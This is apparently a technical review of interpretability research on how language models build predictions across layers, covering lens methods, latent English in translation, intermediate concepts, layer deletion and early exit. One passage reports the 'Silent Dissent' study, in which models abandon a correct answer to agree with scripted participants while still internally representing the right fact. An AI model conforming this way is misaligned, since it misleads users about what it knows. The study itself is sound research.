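Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models. English makes up 89.7 per cent of its training text and Chinese 0.13 per cent. The prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth French word and ends with the opening quotation mark of its translation. The examples make the task clear, so the next token is obvious.

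The researchers also had to know which language a token belongs to, which is often impossible because a token such as “an” is common in English, French and German. They therefore picked Chinese words that Llama 2 stores as one token and whose English translation is also one token. This left 139 words, from which they built 353 translation prompts with French, German or Russian as the source language. At each layer, they recorded the logit lens probability of the correct Chinese word and of its English equivalent. They avoided the tuned lens because a map trained to reproduce the Chinese output would learn to remove any English that appears in the intermediate layers.

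The 80-layer version of Llama 2 goes through three phases.

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Language of the leading word | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none | about 0.2 |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 0.2 |
| 71–80 | 1–2 bits | Chinese | rises to 0.3 |

An even spread over the 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of 15 bits, so the early readouts are close to random. Around the middle of the network, the probability of the English word rises sharply. The probability of the Chinese word grows slowly, overtakes that of the English word and rises steeply in the last five layers. The same pattern appears in the two smaller versions, with 32 and 40 layers, and in a task where the model fills a gap in a Chinese sentence. The source language never gains noticeable probability.

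Entropy rises slightly but stays low while the readout shifts from English to Chinese. Entropy alone would therefore make the prediction look finished by layer 41, when the readout still favoured a word in the wrong language. The early phase is harder to interpret because the logit lens often fails there.

Token energy measures how far a state points towards the vectors in the unembedding matrix:

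energy² = (average squared cosine between the state and the token vectors) / (average squared cosine between pairs of token vectors)

A low value means that most of the state lies in directions with little influence on the word scores.

### Working in English or in concepts

Llama 2 might find the English word first and translate it at the end. Wendler and colleagues favour another explanation, in which the middle layers represent concepts independent of any language. Because most of the training text is English, these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, so the logit lens displays the English word.

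A toy example shows how “flower” could lead in the middle layers even when the model goes on to output “花”. Suppose a state has one number for the concept of a flower and another for the output language. The unembedding row is (2, −1) for “flower” and (1, 3) for “花”. A middle state of (4, 0) contains the concept but no information about the language. It gives “flower” a score of 8 and “花” a score of 4, which makes “flower” e⁴ (about 55) times as likely. If a later layer adds 2 to the language number, the scores become 6 and 10, and “花” is 55 times as likely as “flower”. “Flower” leads in the middle only because its row gives more weight to the concept.

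The low token energy fits this account because it leaves room in the state for content that no output word expresses. It doesn't rule out the other account, since a state could hold an English word along with much other information. The question was still open in 2025, when *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* divided the literature into studies that find a concept space centred on the main training language and studies that find one independent of language. It places the Llama 2 experiment in the language-independent group, although many readers know that experiment for its English words.

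The way a model splits words into tokens also affects the result. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese predictions rose at the same time as English ones or earlier. For the other languages, English still rose first, but its lead was smaller in languages where more of the words were single tokens. Single tokens made up 13 per cent of the Russian words, 43 per cent of the German, 55 per cent of the French and all of the Chinese. A lens can show a concept only through tokens in the model's vocabulary, and English has more whole-word tokens than the other languages. Part of the English phase may therefore come from the vocabulary.

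Some models use an intermediate language other than English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to three models while they worked on science, mathematics and programming problems. In CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese, the top tokens are mostly Japanese from the early layers on. Qwen-3 and Swallow show many Chinese tokens. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, not causal. Japanese and Chinese also share many characters, so it is hard to assign single tokens to one language.

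Claude Sonnet 4.5 can use a direction that decodes to English when it answers in Chinese. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the antonym of “small”, and the Jacobian lens showed the English words “big” and “bigger” in middle layers. When they swapped the directions for these words with those for “long” and “longer”, the answer changed from the Chinese word for “big” to the Chinese word for “long”.

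This makes it unlikely that the English words play no role in the answer. It doesn't settle whether the model works in English, because the lens labels each direction with the word that direction usually produces. If the text used to build the lens is mostly English, the lens would also label a direction "big" if it represented size regardless of language.

### Separating the language from the content

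In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching to test when a state carries the output language and when it carries the content. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time.

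As a control, the researchers copied a state from the translation of a different sentence. If both copies have the same effect, that effect can't depend on which sentence the state came from. They scored the outputs against a correct English translation using chrF++, which measures shared character and word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying a state from below layer 15 changes almost nothing. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain over the model's original output rises from 8.0 to 28.5 points when the state comes from the matching sentence, and from 7.8 to 28.5 when it comes from a different one. The copied state makes the model write in English, but the content still comes from the text of the failing prompt. At layer 17, the matching state produces a larger gain than the different one, 36.1 points compared with 31.8.

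In a reading comprehension task, content arrives at the same layer. When the copied state comes from the same question in another language, accuracy rises from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With a state from a different question, accuracy never gets far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Target languages other than English mostly take effect only at layers 22 to 24, and less reliably. Copying a state from an English-target prompt switched 68 to 94 per cent of outputs to English, but only 44 per cent switched from Khmer to Chinese, and 12 per cent between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish.

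Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first sets English as a default, adds the content one layer later, and settles the target language last. The same order holds in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The English default appears within one layer in Gemma but builds up from layer 10 to layer 13 in Llama.

Calling English the "default" goes beyond what the copying experiment shows, because the states that produced English came from prompts that asked for English. The experiment shows that a request for English takes effect early, but not that a model asked for Chinese first prepares to write English. Some other widely used languages in the Latin alphabet also switch at the early layers, so the contrast may be between common and rare output languages.

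Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the state can hold language and content separately, as Wendler and colleagues' account requires. But it also complicates that account, because the effect of English arrives a layer before the content does. That should not happen if English appeared only because concepts lie near English words.

### A country before its capital

An intermediate word may also be the subject of a question. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium a worked example with France and Paris, then asked for the capital of Poland. They applied the logit lens to the position where the answer begins. Up to layer 14 (counting from 0), the top tokens are fragments such as “A” and “St”. “Poland” is the top token from layer 15 to 18, and “Warsaw” is the top token from layer 19 to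 the end.

The researchers found the same order in two other tasks, capitalising a word and putting a verb into the past tense. They tested six models with between 124 million and 176 billion parameters and kept only the prompts that each model answered correctly. For both the word in the question and the answer, they averaged the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on. In most models, the curve for the question word rises, then falls as the curve for the answer rises. The curves cross at a similar relative depth in models of very different sizes, and the crossing is sharper in larger models.

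Without a worked example, GPT-2 Medium also ranks "Poland" first from layer 18 to 22, but the last layer replaces it with "The". The country can therefore become the top prediction without the capital following in a later layer.

In the successful case, a feed-forward sublayer switches the prediction from the country to its capital at layer 19. To test whether the sublayer's output has the same effect on other prompts, Merullo and colleagues saved the vector it added for Poland. They then ran the model on a repeating list of unrelated words, such as “table mug free China”, which leads it to predict “China”. When they replaced the output of the top six feed-forward sublayers with the saved vector, “Beijing” became the top prediction.

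Across all countries, the correct capital city moved from about tenth place to about third, and it came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. The corresponding vectors put the right word first in 53.5 per cent of cases for capitalisation and 7.8 per cent for the past tense. The method usually moves the right answer up the ranking, but in most cases it does not make the correct capital city or past-tense verb the output.

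Leaving normalisation aside, adding the saved vector changes a token's score by the same amount whatever the country, so the vector alone can't favour Beijing after China and Warsaw after Poland. Suppose a state's scores are 10 for “China”, 7 for “Beijing” and 3 for “Warsaw”, and the vector adds 5 to every capital. Beijing then has the highest score, 12, but it beats Warsaw only because it was already ahead.

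The starting rank supports this explanation, because "Beijing" and its counterparts were already around tenth place in lists that had nothing to do with capitals. The country is the top token in the middle layers, but information that picks out the right capital is probably present there too. The top token then changes abruptly, although the advantage of one capital over the others formed earlier.

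### Unspoken middle terms in two-step questions

In the Poland example, the intermediate word comes from the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues looked for intermediate words that a model has to infer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the animal as a spider. The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model outputs "8".

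To test whether the model uses this word, the researchers swapped it for “ant”. They measured how much of the state lay along the “spider” direction and how much along the “ant” direction, then exchanged the two amounts. For example, a state with 3 units of “spider” and 0.5 of “ant” would end up with 0.5 of “spider” and 3 of “ant”. The rest of the state stayed the same. When they did this at every token position, the model answered “6”.

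They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category as the true middle term. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The “spider” direction might already contain some of the answer “8”. Swapping in “ant” would then bring in some of the “6”, and the experiment would not be evidence of a separate step. In that case, swapping the middle terms should work at the same depth as swapping the answers directly. But in the median trial, swapping the middle terms took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which supports a real intermediate step.

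Gurnee and colleagues also asked how much of the middle term the lens misses. For each concept, such as China, they averaged the states from other prompts that imply it without naming it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the resulting direction into a combination of up to 25 Jacobian lens directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
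|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the concept made of lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The part made of lens directions accounts for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in the concept's direction, yet swapping it works as well as swapping the words. The rest also has an effect, mostly by changing the lens part in later layers. The readable lens part therefore matters most for the answers to these questions.

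Intermediate concepts can also come from images. In *Probing the “Conscious” Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) adapted the lens to models that take images and text. They found that changing an intermediate concept can redirect answers to multi-step questions. The effects were generally larger when they represented a concept by several tokens instead of only its name.

### Readable words that do not change the answer

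Swaps fail often enough that being able to read a concept from the model's state is, on its own, poor evidence that the model uses it. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap, such as France for China, to prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the answer matching the swapped-in concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the state.

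A word that the lens shows clearly can also control one task and have no effect on another. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 received eight short passages in various languages. For a Spanish passage, the lens shows "Spanish" whether the model has to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continues the passage in fluent Spanish. It evidently has another source of information about which language to write.

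A lens can display an intermediate word after the model has already used it. *MicroLens* describes a prompt about Russia where replacing the state at “Russia” with the corresponding state from a prompt about Japan changes the answer to “Tokyo” up to layer 21. From layer 22 on, the answer stays “Moscow” because later positions already hold the necessary information. In an antonym task, the Jacobian lens first ranks “comfortable” among its top five words at layer 23, when changing the state at that word no longer affects the answer.

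In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) found readable intermediate words in four open models, even when the answer contradicted them. Each model first completed a two-step statement, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. Three scripted participants then gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. Ni and Zou checked how often "Spain", which nobody had mentioned, was among the top 100 tokens in selected upper layers, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated country.

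When Qwen3.5-4B adopted the wrong answer, this difference was 85 percentage points with the Jacobian lens and 6 with the logit lens. With the Jacobian lens, the difference was 22 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B and only 3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The models might have recovered the country from their own earlier answers, so Ni and Zou repeated the test with those answers hidden. The differences were then 43 points for Qwen3.5-4B, 29 for Qwen3.6-27B, 37 for Gemma-4-E4B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B.

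These numbers don't estimate how often middle terms are readable in general, because Ni and Zou used only facts the models knew and chose the layers and question types partly because the middle term was readable there, though they used separate questions to choose. The threshold of 100 tokens is also generous. But the results show that a model can represent “Spain” and still output an answer that doesn't follow from it. Strengthening the direction for the middle term restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma, even though the term was about as readable there as in the larger Qwen model.

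### Two paths with the same distance curve

For these tasks, the distance to the final distribution leaves out the most informative part of the trajectory. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens ends up giving “花” a probability of 0.90 and “flower” 0.10. Two trajectories start from a uniform distribution and end at this one. In the first, the model favors “flower” before it favors “花”. In the second, “花” rises directly while the rest of the probability stays spread over the vocabulary.

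| Stage | Through English: “花”, “flower” | Direct: “花”, “flower” | KL divergence on either path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | even spread | even spread | 10.0 |
| Middle | 0.05, 0.90 | 0.083, 0.009 | 2.4 |
| End | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0 |

KL divergence falls by the same amounts on both paths, although the top word in the middle differs. With more layers in between, both curves could be perfectly smooth. Top-1 agreement would distinguish the two paths, but it would count “flower” as an error just as it would “table”. To detect the English phase, a researcher has to track “flower” specifically, which requires knowing in advance which intermediate words are plausible.

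Intermediate results also overlap across layers. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes “( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =” with 49, which requires the intermediate results 21 and 42. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to track the rank of all three numbers. The numbers rise in rank together through the lower part of the middle band and separate only around 71 per cent of the way up, where 21 reaches first place. The number 42 reaches first place about 8 percentage points later, and 49 does so only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model depends on the three values in this order.

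## Which layers form the prediction: interventions and skipped layers

In the arithmetic example, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached first place earlier than 49, which reached it only in the final layers of Claude Opus 4.5. Which layer "forms" the answer therefore depends on what "forms" means. Researchers use the word for at least four different claims about a layer, and each claim needs its own test.

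| Claim | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The answer can be decoded from the state | Train a classifier or a lens on the states | Whether the model uses what the decoder finds |
| The readout no longer changes | Find the settling layer | Whether later layers do work that the lens cannot show |
| The state suffices to produce the answer | Copy the state into another run | How much of the work the later layers still do |
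| The later layers are not needed | Skip them or stop the model early | Whether they matter for other tokens or tasks |

Suppose the state after layer 20 of a 32-layer model holds "France" and "capital", and layer 30 turns the pair into "Paris". A classifier trained on many such states could decode "Paris" at layer 20. Copying the state into an unrelated prompt would probably make the model answer "Paris", because layer 30 would still run. But the logit lens readout would change at layer 30, and a model that stopped at layer 20 would output the wrong word.

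Even if the readout has settled on a word by some layer, copying that layer's state into another prompt may not produce the same prediction. "Paris" may lead from layer 10 onward because nothing in its own prompt favours a different city. If the layer 10 state is copied into a prompt about Italy, attention above layer 10 could bring in "Rome" and put it ahead of "Paris".

### Copying a state from one task into another

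*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested the third claim with two tasks that have different sets of answers. In one, the model labels the sentiment of a text as "positive" or "negative". The other is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. The researchers copied the state at the position where the sentiment answer would appear into the same layer of a multiple-choice run, then ran the remaining layers.

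Pythia-6.9B still answers the exam question with one of the four letters if the copy happens in an early layer, but it answers "positive" or "negative" if the copy happens in a later layer.

Some switch like this has to happen. After the last layer, the output depends only on the copied state, so the answer must come from the sentiment run. A state copied near the first layer holds little more than the current token, and attention can still collect everything else from the multiple-choice prompt. The depth of the switch is informative because it marks the point after which the remaining layers can no longer restore the answer letters.

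Gupta and colleagues compared this depth with a transition layer from the tuned lens, defined as the first layer at which the valid options fill the top places of the readout (the top four for the exam questions and the top two for sentiment). The average transition layer matched the switch well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B. Since the copying experiment doesn't use a lens, this match is good evidence that the tuned lens detects something the model depends on.

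The match failed in Llama 3 8B. In the examples examined, "neutral" ranked in the top two for sentiment although it wasn't an option, and a lower-case letter sometimes displaced one of the four capitals. Most of the right tokens had risen in the lens's rankings much earlier than the strict definition indicated. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few examples chosen after the mismatch appeared.

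The experiment shows only when the state carries the set of possible answers, because the researchers counted both "positive" and "negative" as sentiment answers, regardless of which was correct for the source text. A state that carried only the instruction to choose between these two words would give the same result as one that carried a judgment of the text's sentiment.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model collects the options in the first half of its layers and reasons about them in the second half. They base the second claim on the readouts. In the exam questions, the leading letter keeps changing but tends to be A in the middle layers, and in the sentiment task "positive" leads on average until the last layer. Researchers could test for a choice directly by copying states between two exam questions with different correct letters, much as Qian and Scherrer compared states from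 matching and different sentences.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Skipping a layer tests how much a model's predictions depend on it. Lad and colleagues skipped each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text, and also swapped neighbouring layers. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because removing it severely damaged their predictions. Without it, the models spread their probability over many tokens instead of repeating a single one.

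The last layer was also sensitive in some models. Swapping it with the layer below ruined the Pythia models' predictions but mostly preserved GPT-2's. Between the first and last layers, deletion did little damage and swapping did even less. Belrose and colleagues got similar results when they deleted layers. Only the first was crucial, and deleting any of the others barely raised perplexity.

The first layer may be special because it works as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward sublayer run in parallel, so the first feed-forward sublayer receives only the current token's embedding. Later layers were trained on input that included the first layer's output, and without it they receive states unlike any from training.

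The small effect of swapping suggests that neighbouring layers depend only weakly on each other. This may not hold for newer models. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in Llama 3 and Gemma partly cancel what the previous layer added, so a swap could do more harm in those models.

A model may need most of its layers even if deleting any one of them doesn't change its prediction. Suppose the score for "Paris" starts 5 points behind the score for "the", and each of ten layers adds 1 point to its lead, so that it finishes 5 points ahead. Deleting any one layer leaves "Paris" 4 points ahead, but deleting six leaves it 1 point behind, because it needs at least six of the layers to overtake "the".

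An average over positions can also hide tokens that depend heavily on one layer. In a model with 22 middle layers, deleting any one of them might change the top token at 5 per cent of positions. If each deletion affected mostly different positions, every prediction could depend on some middle layer, because 22 times 5 per cent is 110 per cent. The deletions probably change the same uncertain predictions each time, but the average would be the same in both cases.

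Lad and colleagues use these results, along with other measurements, to propose four stages.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Sensitivity to deletion, and more attention to the previous five tokens than in later layers |
| Feature engineering | Builds up information about the context | Classifiers improve while the logit lens readout hardly approaches the final distribution |
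| Prediction ensembling | Turns this information into candidate tokens | Token-promoting neurons become common and KL divergence falls faster |
| Residual sharpening | Removes what the prediction no longer needs | Token-suppressing neurons outnumber promoting ones, and feed-forward outputs are largest |

Ensembling is the idea that many components contribute to the prediction of the next token, which would explain why a model can lose one layer without much damage. To test this, the researchers trained classifiers to predict from the activity of 32 promoting and suppressing neurons whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used groups of neurons did better than those that used single neurons, and some of the groups did better than the model itself. This shows that the evidence is spread over many neurons, but a classifier can combine signals that the model never adds together.

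The deletion experiments clearly separate the ends of the network from the middle, but they give little reason to divide the middle into two stages. The boundary between those two stages depends largely on the logit lens, and the tuned lens shows steadier progress in the same model families. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy, with several stages sometimes running at once. They also note that averaging over tokens may hide differences between types of token.

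### Layers for the current token and layers for later ones

A layer can help predict the next token or prepare information that later positions will use. Csordás and colleagues separated these roles in Llama 3.1 70B, where the layers' relative contributions drop sharply around the middle. In much of the first half, the contributions partly oppose what is already in the residual stream, and in the second half they tend to reinforce it.

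The researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

where c is what the later layer adds in a normal run and c′ is what it adds after the skip. They recorded the largest change over all positions and prompts, because a layer might matter only in rare cases. They also measured the largest change in the output probabilities.

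Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but affected the output about as much. Layers in the second half therefore seem to contribute to the prediction without building much on one another.

In a second version, the researchers skipped the layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network now had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. KL divergence also begins to fall at about the same depth. Together, these results suggest that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token.

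Part of the decline follows from the architecture. A layer's output can reach later positions only through the attention of higher layers, so the last layer's output can't reach them. But this can't explain the drop in the middle, because in a model with 80 layers, the output of layer 41 could still pass through 39 attention sublayers.

The two findings are not equally strong, because both rely on the largest change. A late layer that matters at only one position in a thousand will still look important for the output. The finding of weak influence on later positions is more convincing, since even the largest effect was small. The choice of measure may also explain why these late layers look important here, while deleting single layers did little damage on average in the experiments by Lad and colleagues.

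The 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models show a weaker version of the same pattern. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the early layers seem to collect information separately, and the model starts to combine it across positions only around layer 40. The late layers again have little effect on later tokens, but the early layers don't build on one another as they do in Llama.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

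Problems with more steps might be expected to need more layers, because a layer can use an intermediate result only if a lower layer has already computed it. To check this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = Σ ℓ · e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ)

Here e(ℓ) measures how much skipping layer ℓ affects later positions. If layers 1, 2 and 3 have importances of 3, 2 and 1, the score is (1 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 6, or about 1.7. The score rises when importance shifts towards higher layers.

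The score did not rise with the difficulty level of competition maths problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. The researchers used 20 examples per level and found the same result in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. In a separate test, they replaced the state of one token at one layer with an uninformative average. In Llama, all the numbers in an arithmetic problem stayed important until about the middle of the network, whether they were needed early or late in the calculation.

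This seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues, who conclude that models use more layers for harder predictions, but the two studies measure different things. Gupta and colleagues record the layer at which the model's final prediction first ranks top in the tuned lens readout at the current position. They compare function words with nouns, and the first token of an answer with the ones after it. Csordás and colleagues measure which layers affect later positions, and compare whole problems.

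Both results can be true. A rare word can become the top prediction at a later layer than a frequent one without any extra computation. The depth score is based on later positions, which layers in the second half of the network hardly affect, so it would also miss extra refinement of the current token in those layers. A direct comparison would skip late layers for easy and hard tokens and measure how much the prediction at the current position worsens.

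The depth score can miss other changes. It would stay the same if a harder problem doubled the importance of every layer, or if a two-step question used layers 20 and 40 and a three-step question used layers 20, 30 and 40, with each layer equally important. The result is reasonable evidence against a general shift to higher layers, but weaker evidence that these models don't combine intermediate results.

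The Claude models are a counterexample to any such general claim, since in both the two-step questions and the arithmetic example they used intermediate results at earlier layers than the answers. No one has applied both methods to the same model, so the difference may come from the models or from the tests.

Training can also change how a model uses its layers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers, especially when the models learned to predict only the answers, not the questions. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on similar problems made little difference. The comparison relies on a few examples that the researchers inspected by hand, but it suggests that the transformer design does not by itself force a fixed depth.

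They also trained linear maps from the states of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to those of a 14-billion-parameter one, to see what extra layers add. States at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. The spread may be uneven, because Lombardo and colleagues found that deeper Qwen2.5 models have most of their extra layers in the middle phase.

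### Removing the directions that a lens can read

Researchers can also remove part of what the states carry through a layer, rather than the layer itself. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers removed the ten most active Jacobian lens directions at each token position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the ten tokens that the model would normally have ranked highest at that position, so as not to delete the answer itself. In the question about the animal that spins webs, this could remove "spider" while keeping "8". The three strengths of removal they used differed in how many layers the band covered.

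According to the paper, the model still writes fluently, understands its input and makes many simple inferences, but it struggles with more complex reasoning that it has to do internally. A layer can therefore carry readable content that only some tasks need.

The exception for likely output tokens probably helps preserve ordinary prediction, because it protects the directions most closely tied to the next word. The removal may also be incomplete, since states in the middle band have a median of about 25 active lens directions. Damage of any kind tends to impair performance more on demanding tasks, so a loss of reasoning ability is not specific evidence by itself. The swaps provide more specific evidence because they change the answer to a predictable alternative instead of only making it worse.

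Swapping lens directions for numbers changed a model's answers about line length but not where it broke lines in ordinary prediction. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no number words. Replacing the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed this to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed "F" to "S".

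The pattern held across 11 passages. The model evidently tracks the line length in both cases, but it uses the readable directions only when it has to report the length or calculate with it. A lens can therefore miss information that the next token depends on, even in layers where the lens reads other content well.

### Stopping the model early

Early exit means stopping at an intermediate layer and using its readout as the output. If later layers were often unnecessary, early exit would save time and computing power. Gupta and colleagues describe some of their experiments as early exiting, but they ran the whole model and counted how often the tuned lens agreed with it. This count measures agreement at individual positions and doesn't show how stopping early would affect a text.

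Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how many layers a model could skip under favourable conditions. Their procedure compares the logit lens scores at each layer with the final scores, which a real system wouldn't know in advance, and stops once the cosine similarity between the two passes a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

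| Model | MMLU accuracy, full model and early exit | Layers skipped | Maths accuracy, full model and early exit | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.41, 0.38 | 4.69% | 0.21, 0.17 | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.54, 0.52 | 0.18% | 0.37, 0.33 | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.32% | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.24, 0.24 | 0% | 0.53, 0.53 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.10% | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.62% |
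| gpt-oss-20B | 0.74, 0.69 | 7.26% | 0.61, 0.57 | 4.48% |

Even the largest saving, in gpt-oss-20B, is less than two of its 24 layers per token. For Llama 3 8B, the saving on MMLU is about one layer for every 17 tokens. Wei and colleagues conclude that newer generations offer less room for early exit. The drop from Llama 2 to Llama 3 supports this, but gpt-oss-20B is one of the newest models in the comparison and saves the most. With only 100 questions per dataset, small differences in accuracy are uncertain.

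The savings are far smaller than the settling layers would suggest. Hu found that two thirds of the tokens from Llama-3.1-8B had settled before the last quarter of the layers. Skipping the remaining layers once the top token had settled would save at least a quarter of the layers for those tokens, or about 17 per cent overall. Models also rank differently by savings than by settling layer, since most tokens in gpt-oss-20B settle late.

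Hu's text was repetitive, which may have made tokens settle earlier, but the choice of similarity measure probably matters too. Adding the same constant to every logit can change the cosine similarity but not the probabilities. For example, the logit pairs (11, 10) and (10, 11) favour different tokens, yet their cosine similarity is above 0.99. Subtracting 10 from every logit lowers the similarity to zero. The procedure could therefore stop when the top token is still wrong, or continue long after it is right, so its savings are not a strict upper limit on what early exit could achieve.

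Early exit also removes the layers that convert the state into output coordinates. Csordás and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, though its maths performance suffered. Removing a block of layers can leave the final ones in place, so a model may tolerate it much better than an early exit. If early exit saves little computation, this therefore shows that the final output step can't use the earlier states as they are, but not that the last layers work out the answer.

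The effect of skipping layers also depends on the task. Qwen2.5-7B lost little accuracy when Deng switched off its last layers, but it only had to choose between two words. When a model writes free text, one wrong token can cause errors in all the later ones. Stopping early at a token also leaves the upper layers with no state at that position for later tokens to attend to. This might do little harm in Llama 3.1 70B, because the upper half of its layers has little effect on later tokens.

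Wei and colleagues also calculate an adaptability score, which combines each layer's similarity to the final output with the share of layers left to skip. By this score, larger models are usually better suited to early exit than smaller ones, and base models are usually better suited than versions trained to follow instructions. In Pythia 12B, middle layers became less similar to the final layer during training. Wei and colleagues recommend early exit mainly for standard transformers with more than 20 billion parameters.

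That recommendation needs more direct evidence. Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B have nearly the same score, 0.52 and 0.51, but on MMLU Llama 2 7B skipped 47 times as large a share of its layers as Qwen3-8B did. The largest standard transformer in the table has 8 billion parameters. Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-20B use a different design that activates only some of their weights for each token.

The study also tests models that were not trained for early exit. Wei and colleagues point out that earlier work improved early-exit results by fine-tuning the model or adding trained output heads to intermediate layers. If such a model can stop early, the training may have caused it to form its answer in earlier layers, or the new heads may decode states that the original output matrix could not.
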